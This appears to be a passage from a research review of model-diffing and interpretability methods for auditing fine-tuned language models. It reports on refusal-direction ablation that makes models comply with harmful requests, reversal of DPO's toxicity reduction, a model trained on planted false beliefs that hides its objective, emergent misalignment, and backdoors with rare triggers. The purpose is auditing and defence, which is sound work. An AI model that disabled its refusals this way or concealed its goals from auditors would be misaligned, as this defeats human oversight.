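Some value vectors promote insults and swear words. DPO left the key and value vectors almost unchanged, with cosine similarities above 0.99. Small changes in earlier layers shifted the input x, so that k · x fell and the toxic neurons became less active. For instance, if k = (1, 0) and x moves from (2, 1) to (0.5, 1), then k · x falls from 2 to 0.5, although the neuron is the same.

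Lee and colleagues also reversed DPO's effect on toxicity by multiplying the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten, which raised the toxicity score to 0.458, about its level before training. They concluded that DPO bypasses the ability to produce toxic text instead of removing it.

The ability clearly remained, but the experiment doesn't show that DPO had worked by turning down those neurons, because turning up seven toxic neurons could make a model toxic regardless of what had made it polite. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, which shares an author with the first paper. They took four untuned models and set the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity to their average activations after DPO. If DPO worked mainly through these neurons, this change should have reproduced most of its effect.

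| Model | Toxicity before DPO | Toxicity after DPO | Share of the reduction from the 256 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 23.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2.5% |

Most of the effect came from small shifts across many neurons. In each model, 52–58% of neurons shifted in a way that reduced toxicity, and the rest shifted the other way. Patching only the neurons that reduced toxicity lowered it further than DPO did in two models and slightly less in the other two. The patch could beat DPO because it left out the neurons that pushed towards toxicity.

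Yang and colleagues correct the claim about a few neurons, but their results still favour the reuse of old features over the creation of new ones. The cosine similarity between value vectors before and after DPO was 0.99, so the MLPs were writing nearly the same directions in different amounts. Neither paper tested whether the combined shift in the residual stream was a direction the untuned model already used.

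### Do base models already refuse?

Refusal appears to be a product of safety training. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found one direction that controlled refusal in each of 13 chat models (*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, 2024). Removing the direction made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

The base versions of Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and LLaMA 1 7B also refused harmful requests, 48% of them on average, compared with 90% for the chat versions. Both groups refused only about 3% of harmless requests. The exact rates depend on the wording of the prompt and on detecting refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", so they matter less than the fact that refusal was common before chat tuning.

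In the Gemma and Qwen base models, adding the chat model's refusal direction increased refusals, and removing it almost eliminated them. The removal result is the stronger evidence that chat tuning reinforced an existing mechanism, because the base models produced those refusals without any steering.

In LLaMA 1 7B, by contrast, removing the refusal direction barely changed how often the base model refused. Adding a direction derived from the base model's own activations often made it say it didn't understand the request or couldn't carry it out, while its chat version gave long moral explanations. Tuning may have created a new mechanism here, but the base model was less capable, which could explain some of the difference.

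LLaMA 1's pretraining data came mostly from before the release of ChatGPT. Newer pretraining data can contain chatbot answers from the web, and Qwen's developers have also added instruction data to pretraining. A "base" model may therefore have learned refusal from other chat models. This means a feature that existed before a model's chat tuning can still come from text written by a tuned model.

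These results also make the refusal latents in Minder and colleagues' crosscoder harder to interpret. The latents may be new directions, or tuning may have extended an old refusal direction to new contexts, such as the chat template. Comparing the two sets of results can't show which is true, because the crosscoder work used Gemma 2 2B and the base-model tests used Gemma 2 9B.

There may also be no single refusal feature to trace. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering along four distinct directions produced refusals in four different styles. Producing refusals by steering along one direction therefore doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction.

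### What does steering a base model prove?

Steering tests how later layers respond to a direction. It doesn't test whether earlier layers ever produce that direction. Suppose that a later neuron's output is

max(0, s − 5)

where s is the strength of the direction, and that s never exceeds 2 when the base model processes real text. The neuron is then always silent. A researcher who adds 8 to s will switch it on and may produce a striking change in behaviour, although the base model never uses this pathway.

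In *Delta-Crosscoder*, steering with one latent made a base model endorse baking cakes at 450°F. The model had probably already learned about ovens and about agreeing with people, and strong enough steering combined the two. So it would be odd to conclude that the model had believed this all along.

So the inference from "steering works" to "the feature was already there" needs further support:

- The push should keep the activation within the range that occurs on ordinary text.
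- Equally large pushes in other directions that the model uses should have less effect.
- The direction should be active in the base model without steering, in contexts that make sense.
- Removing it should weaken the behaviour where the base model already shows it.

Refusal passes the removal test in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B but fails it in LLaMA 1 7B. Even this test isn't conclusive, since a direction can carry several kinds of information and removing it may affect behaviour through an unexpected mechanism.

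*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) applies some of this reasoning to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow bad behaviour, such as giving harmful advice, makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects. The researchers compared GPT-4o before and after such training, using a sparse dictionary built before the training. One latent became much more active in the misaligned models. In pretraining text, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers called it a "toxic persona" latent.

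Adding this latent's direction to the original GPT-4o made it give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the tuned models made them behave better. Steering the original model would be weak evidence of reuse on its own, but it is more convincing here because the latent was already active on pretraining text, where its meaning fits the later behaviour. The study therefore shows that an old feature contributed to the misalignment. It doesn't show whether new features did too, because its dictionary predates the tuning and can only describe changes in terms of old directions.

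### Information that the answers don't use

Tuning can also change behaviour by connecting information already in the model to the answer, or by disconnecting it. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested this on six base models and their tuned versions, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Qwen3, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5 families.

Laubrock trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations, and compared their sensitivity (d′) with that of the model's own answers. A d′ of 0 means the probe or model can't distinguish two classes, and a negative d′ means it tends to rank them in the wrong order. A general bias towards one answer can't make d′ negative, because it shifts the scores of both classes equally.

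One task was to judge whether a statement such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" was true. The maximum possible score was 4.54:

| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers, tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
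| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

Every base model contained the information needed to answer correctly, but four of the six used it badly or not at all. Tuning fixed this in all four, though the evidence from the two Gemma models is weaker because their base versions gave only about a fifth to a quarter of their probability to the words "True" and "False". Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already used the information before tuning, and OLMo 3 became slightly worse after it.

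The table alone might suggest that tuning changed only the readout. To test this, Laubrock copied activations between the base and SFT versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, one layer and one part of the prompt at a time. The Apertus results fit a changed readout. Activations from the tokens after the statement transferred 96% of the repair by layer 10, while activations from the statement itself never transferred more than 23%.

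OLMo 2 was the clearest exception. Copying only the SFT model's layer 12 activations for the statement into the base model produced 82% of the repair, even though all the later layers were still the base model's. So tuning had changed how OLMo 2 encoded the negated statement, and the base model's later layers could already use the new encoding correctly. The result was similar when the statement came before the question, so the change didn't come only from the model processing the statement in light of the question. The probe didn't detect this change because its score was at the maximum both before and after tuning.

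The other main task was to tell human-written German texts from AI-written ones. Probes did well on all three text collections, but the models' answers were often near or below chance. Tuning lowered the answers' d′ by 0.34 on average, with a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.56. It fell in 14 of 18 comparisons, though individual results varied a lot with the wording of the prompt.

Saying that the model "represented" AI authorship is a fairly weak claim. On short chat messages, the probes had a median d′ of 1.35, while a classifier that used only word frequencies reached 1.73. The probes may have picked up only the vocabulary of the text, which any language model has to encode. They show that information about authorship was available, but they don't show that the model had a feature for it.

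In Apertus, replacing the first 8 of the SFT model's 32 layers with those from the base model raised the score on textbook summaries from −0.04 to 0.59. This showed that the change was not confined to the end of the network. But the hybrid also scored higher than the base model, which scored 0.43, so combining layers has effects of its own and this method can't locate the change precisely.

Laubrock then ran a controlled training experiment. Every version of OLMo 2 7B was trained on the same 20,000 conversations. Some were also trained on 1,994 news texts correctly labeled as human or AI writing, and others on the same texts with random labels. On new news texts, the models trained with correct labels reached a d′ of 4.28, and those trained with random labels reached 0.13. Probes trained on the base model's activations for the texts still worked almost perfectly after tuning, so training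 on the labels had mainly changed the readout.

The same training made the answers worse than chance on chat messages, at −0.58. A probe for AI-written news, fitted to the base model before any of this training, also ranked the chat messages the wrong way round. Its scores had a correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, but only 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels. This is strong evidence that tuning connected the answers to information already in the base model, even where that information was misleading. It doesn't explain the original decline, because the ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce that decline.

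### How superficial is alignment?

Under the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023, a model gains nearly all of its knowledge in pretraining, and later training mainly teaches it which format and style to use. Laubrock cites supporting findings that a few good examples or a well-chosen prompt can get a base model to produce much of a tuned model's behaviour. The surviving abilities in the toxicity and letter-counting experiments also fit the hypothesis.

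One objection is that performance can keep improving with more fine-tuning data, which would be surprising if the model only had to learn a style. The box experiment is also hard to describe as a change of format, since tuning on arithmetic made the model better at tracking objects. *Represented but misread* adds that tuning can alter early layers, change how a model encodes a statement, and raise accuracy from below chance to perfect.

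People disagree partly because they use one name for several claims. Tuning might add little knowledge but still change much of the model's computation, and even a small change in computation can have large effects. The evidence supports the claim that tuned models rely heavily on what they learned in pretraining, but not the further claims that tuning affects only the last layers or only the style of the answer.

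For a safety audit, a change in how a model uses an existing feature can matter as much as a new feature. Tuning could make a model more dangerous by strengthening an old persona, or by making its answers stop reflecting information it still has. A list of new directions would not show either change. Apart from the GPT-4o study, most of the direct comparisons above involve supervised tuning or DPO on models with at most 12 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about what long RL runs do to much larger models.

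## Does looking inside find more than comparing outputs?

Anyone who can read a model's activations can also read its answers, usually with much less effort. If the answers already show that tuning made a model give dangerous financial advice, a latent for dangerous financial advice may help explain the change, but it doesn't reveal a new one. Finding the latent also requires training a dictionary, which can introduce decomposition artifacts. Internal methods therefore need an output comparison as a baseline, on the same models and with similar effort.

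In principle, activations contain at least as much information as outputs, because the model computes its outputs from them. But an internal method reports only a summary of the activations, such as an average or a list of latents, and that summary can omit a change that is obvious in the outputs.

The output-only baseline also has to be strong. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, investigators who could only chat with the models did very well on those that play a secret-word game, because those models talk openly about the game. The investigators' overall score was low, but they saw only sampled answers, not the probabilities behind them, so the outputs may still have contained the information they needed.

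### How Diff Mining works

*Diff Mining*, by Kocher and colleagues, uses those probabilities. At each position in a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. For a token v after the text x, the logit difference is

Δᵥ(x) = ℓ_tuned,ᵥ(x) − ℓ_base,ᵥ(x)

In one model trained on false facts about cakes, the logit of "cake" rose at 29,862 of 30,000 positions in ordinary web text, by 2.94 on average. If the other logits stay the same, a rise of that size makes an unlikely token about 19 times as probable. A token that had a probability of one in a million would then appear about once in 50,000 tokens, so someone reading the model's answers would probably never notice the change.

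The basic method has three steps:

1. Run both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 general web texts.
2. At each position, list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most.
3. Count how often each token appears in these lists, and report the 100 most frequent.

Here is an invented example with three positions and lists of two tokens:

| Position | cake | oven | river | the | Two largest rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
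| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | cake, oven |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0 | river, cake |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | cake, oven |

"Cake" comes first with a count of 3. Averaging the rises would have put "river" first, with an average of 4, because of a single large value. Kocher and colleagues found that simple averages gave noisy results or none.

The method takes little compute because it processes only 30,000 positions and doesn't train a dictionary. The two models must share a vocabulary, and the auditor needs the probabilities of unlikely tokens, which many commercial services don't provide.

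A single list can mix several effects of tuning. To separate them, the researchers put the largest rises in a matrix M, with a row for each position and a column for each token, and approximate it as

M ≈ WH

Each row of H is a topic, a group of tokens that tend to rise together, and W records how strongly each topic applies at each position. No entry in W or H can be negative. Suppose the rises for "cake", "oven", "code" and "script" are (2, 1, 0, 0) at one position, (0, 0, 3, 3) at another and (2, 1, 3, 3) at a third. Two topics, (2, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), are enough to reproduce all three sets of rises. The third set, for example, is the first topic plus three times the second.

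### Does it beat the Activation Difference Lens?

Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens (ADL) on versions of Qwen3 1.7B trained on the cake documents. The training data ranged from those documents alone to a mixture with twice as much ordinary text. At every ratio, including the diluted ones where ADL had done poorly, Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens, and a GPT-5 investigator given its list described the training better.

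Three of the paper's four authors had worked on ADL, so they probably ran it competently. But they used only its logit-lens readout, and the original study had found Patchscope more informative. All the models compared came from one family and learned about one topic.

The result also doesn't show that outputs contain a clearer signal than activations. ADL averages over texts before reading anything, while Diff Mining reads every position separately and then counts. Averaging also worked badly on logits, so the counting may explain much of the lead. Kocher and colleagues note that one could apply the same counting to logit-lens or Patchscope readouts from inside the network, which would test whether the lead comes from the counting or from using outputs.

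### Can it find planted biases?

A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released for research on auditing. It had learned 52 false beliefs about what reward models (the models that score answers in reinforcement learning) prefer, and then learned to hide its objective. Kocher and colleagues ran Diff Mining on general web text and found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. These are some of them, with the share of positions at which each was among the 100 largest rises:

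| Token | Share of positions | Related belief: reward models prefer |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 60.6% | none in particular, but all 52 concern AI |
| Kotlin | 14.9% | Kotlin code without nullable types |
| chocolate | 12.5% | recipes that include chocolate |
| atomic | 11.5% | answers that quote an element's atomic number |
| decimal | 10.8% | numbers with a decimal place |
| math | 8.9% | telling users that maths can be difficult |
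| for | 7.7% | no related belief |

"Kotlin" and "chocolate" are hard to explain as coincidences. But the researchers already had the list of 52 beliefs when they matched tokens to it, and the paper doesn't report how many matches to expect by chance. The list covers at least 15 programming and web languages, so a model tuned on ordinary code might match several beliefs. Running the method on a matched control and comparing the resulting tokens with the same list would give an estimate of how many matches occur by chance.

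A token also gives only the subject of a belief, so nobody would guess from "math" that the model believes it should reassure people. Some beliefs appeared only with particular texts. Multilingual text raised words for colours, which relate to a belief about Spanish answers, and a set of maths problems raised "odds". An auditor who doesn't know the beliefs would have to try many kinds of text, although each attempt takes little effort.

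### Comparing answers in words

In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 real user prompts to both models in a pair. They then compared two ways of describing the differences between the models, using only the models' answers.

In the simpler method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers. The researchers group similar differences, and the language model summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "the tuned model gives shorter answers". They drop a group if fewer than 65% of its differences point to the same model.

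The dictionary-based method feeds each prompt and answer to a separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, which has a sparse dictionary. The method selects the latents that are active much more often on one compared model's answers than on the other's, and a language model turns them into hypotheses. Because the dictionary is never applied to the internals of the two compared models, the study tests whether a dictionary helps in reading their answers, not whether looking inside them helps.

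To measure how well a hypothesis generalises, a judge model looked at answers to 500 new prompts without knowing which model wrote which answer. It decided whether the behaviour applied and, if so, which answer showed it more:

frequency = cases where the behaviour applies / all cases

accuracy = cases where the judge picks the predicted model / cases where the behaviour applies

An earlier measure was frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A behaviour that applies in 10% of cases and always identifies the right model would score 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. One that always applies but identifies the right model only 55% of the time would also score 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, though an auditor would care far more about the first.

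Three other language models rated each hypothesis from 1 to 5 for interestingness and abstraction. Interestingness meant how much the hypothesis would matter if true. For abstraction, 1 meant a detail about single tokens and 5 meant a broad pattern of behaviour. The model pairs were a Qwen model and a version tuned on risky financial advice, a Gemma model and a version tuned to assume that the user is female, and two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

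| Average score | Language-model descriptions | Dictionary-based method |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Qwen and Gemma | above 87% | above 87% |
| Accuracy, Gemini | 63.4% | 72.3% |
| Frequency, Gemma | 48.4% | 61.4% |
| Interestingness, Qwen | 2.24 | 2.71 |
| Abstraction, Gemma | 4.17 | 2.71 |
| Abstraction, range over the three pairs | 3.8–4.3 | 2.4–3.5 |

The dictionary was somewhat better on some measures, but its frequency for Gemma rests on only 15 hypotheses. The methods differ most clearly in how abstract their descriptions are. For the newer Gemini release, one method found more use of tables, and the other found more pipe and hyphen characters, which draw the tables. A more abstract description isn't necessarily better, but the one about tables is easier to use.

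Some of the findings were easy to confirm without a judge. The share of Gemini answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. The tuned Qwen model's answers averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 before tuning, and only the simpler method had detected this drop.

Both methods also found the Qwen model's harmful advice. The simpler method's hypothesis about it was 100% accurate but had a frequency of only 3.4%. At that rate, 50 randomly chosen prompts would have about an 18% chance of producing no example, while 1,000 would almost certainly produce some. A short conversation can be a poor baseline even for a behaviour that isn't hidden.

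### How output comparisons mislead

Comparing outputs avoids the artifacts that come from applying sparse dictionaries to the compared models, but it has other problems. Kocher and colleagues split the logit differences of a model trained on both cakes and code comments into five topics, and only two matched those subjects. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the training documents' headings. The other two grouped word endings and words with the same capitalisation. The format really had changed the model, but an auditor could waste time looking for a meaning. Mixing in web text also raised pornographic tokens in many cases, which someone might mistake for a planted behaviour.

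Kempf and colleagues also looked for the positions where two models' predictions disagreed most relative to their uncertainty, and sampled continuations from there. For the two Gemini releases, this mostly revealed formatting differences, such as whether a formula was enclosed in single or double dollar signs.

Judge models add another source of error. Two answers about packing for Morocco both advised modest clothing, "especially for women", but the same judge labeled only one of them as assuming a female user. Two judges also gave different results on whether the base or the tuned Gemma model made this assumption more often on English prompts.

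The most serious problem is that the prompts may never trigger the behaviour. Neither of the two main methods found the Gemma model's assumption about the user's gender, although it appeared when the researchers asked questions like what to wear to a wedding. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were well suited to revealing it. Even when each model answered each of those prompts 200 times, fewer than 7% of answers assumed a female user, and the two models did not differ significantly. Both methods instead detected shorter and more repetitive answers, which were real side effects of the tuning.

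Comparing two models' probabilities on existing text requires no prompt that triggers the behaviour. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) does this by grouping contexts where one model predicts the next word better than the other, such as "were" in "if you were". But the text still has to include the relevant contexts.

### Do auditors find more with internal tools?

In the benchmark of Sheshadri and colleagues, an investigating agent that could only chat with the model identified the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools used only the model's text and raised this rate to 51.6–58.0%. They used a second language model to write many varied prompts, such as unfinished documents for the model under investigation to continue. No tool that used the model's internals did as well overall, and one that steered the model towards honesty lowered the rate to 22.3%, partly because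 steering produced confessions to faults the model didn't have.

In one case, how useful a sparse dictionary appeared depended on the baseline. The agent discovered a model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with the dictionary, compared with 1 of 16 with chat alone and 15 of 16 with each of two of the text-based tools.

These results are stronger evidence against these particular tools than against model diffing. The internal tools were applied only to the tuned model, without subtracting the base. The text-based tools' lead also depended on automatic prompt writing. Without it, the same techniques did no better than chat.

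*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compares the two approaches more directly on the same benchmark. Its internal method keeps only the strongest direction of each weight update. Its output method amplifies the logit differences between the tuned model and a reference model, so suppressed tokens appear in the text. The internal method did much better than earlier methods on models trained on synthetic documents, but stayed near the baseline on models trained on example conversations. The output method performed as well as the internal method and could also use a reference other than the base model.

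### What internal methods can add

The best-supported argument for internal methods is that they can locate a mechanism. Laubrock's patching experiments traced similar improvements in OLMo 2 and Apertus to different internal changes, a difference that comparing answers alone couldn't have shown. But such results come from careful experiments on particular behaviours, and a list of unexplained latents doesn't locate a mechanism.

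Internal methods can also be used to change a model's behaviour. Subtracting the "toxic persona" direction made misaligned versions of GPT-4o behave better, which is good evidence that internal findings can help with repair. Auditors can also intervene using only outputs, by adding a multiple of the logit difference as the model generates text. This makes rare tuned behaviours more common, though Kocher and colleagues point out that the text can become incoherent before the behaviour appears. Few of the studies compare an internal repair with the best repair that uses only outputs, so it is unclear whether internal interventions are necessary.

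For safety, the most important argument for looking inside a model is that it may reveal changes that ordinary prompts don't trigger. If a backdoor's trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, 1,000 random prompts have about a 0.1% chance of including it. ADL works on narrowly trained models without a trigger, but so does Diff Mining, which compares outputs, so success on unrelated text doesn't favour internal methods.

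*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) offers more specific evidence, using a method that trains a harmless reference model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on ordinary text. Because that text contains no triggers, the reference should learn the suspect's normal computation but not any hidden behavior. The auditor then looks for prompts on which the two models' activations still differ. Like a matched control, the reference helps remove generic training effects, and building it doesn't require the suspect's training data.

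In a discussion of the forum post *you can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to*, the researchers say that the flagged prompts are often only close to a trigger and don't set off the hidden behaviour. This is an advantage over reading the model's answers, because an auditor could get a warning before finding the trigger. They also accept that many flags are false alarms. The model's token probabilities might shift on the same near-trigger prompts, so a test of whether the internals were necessary would also have to run a method like Diff Mining on those prompts.
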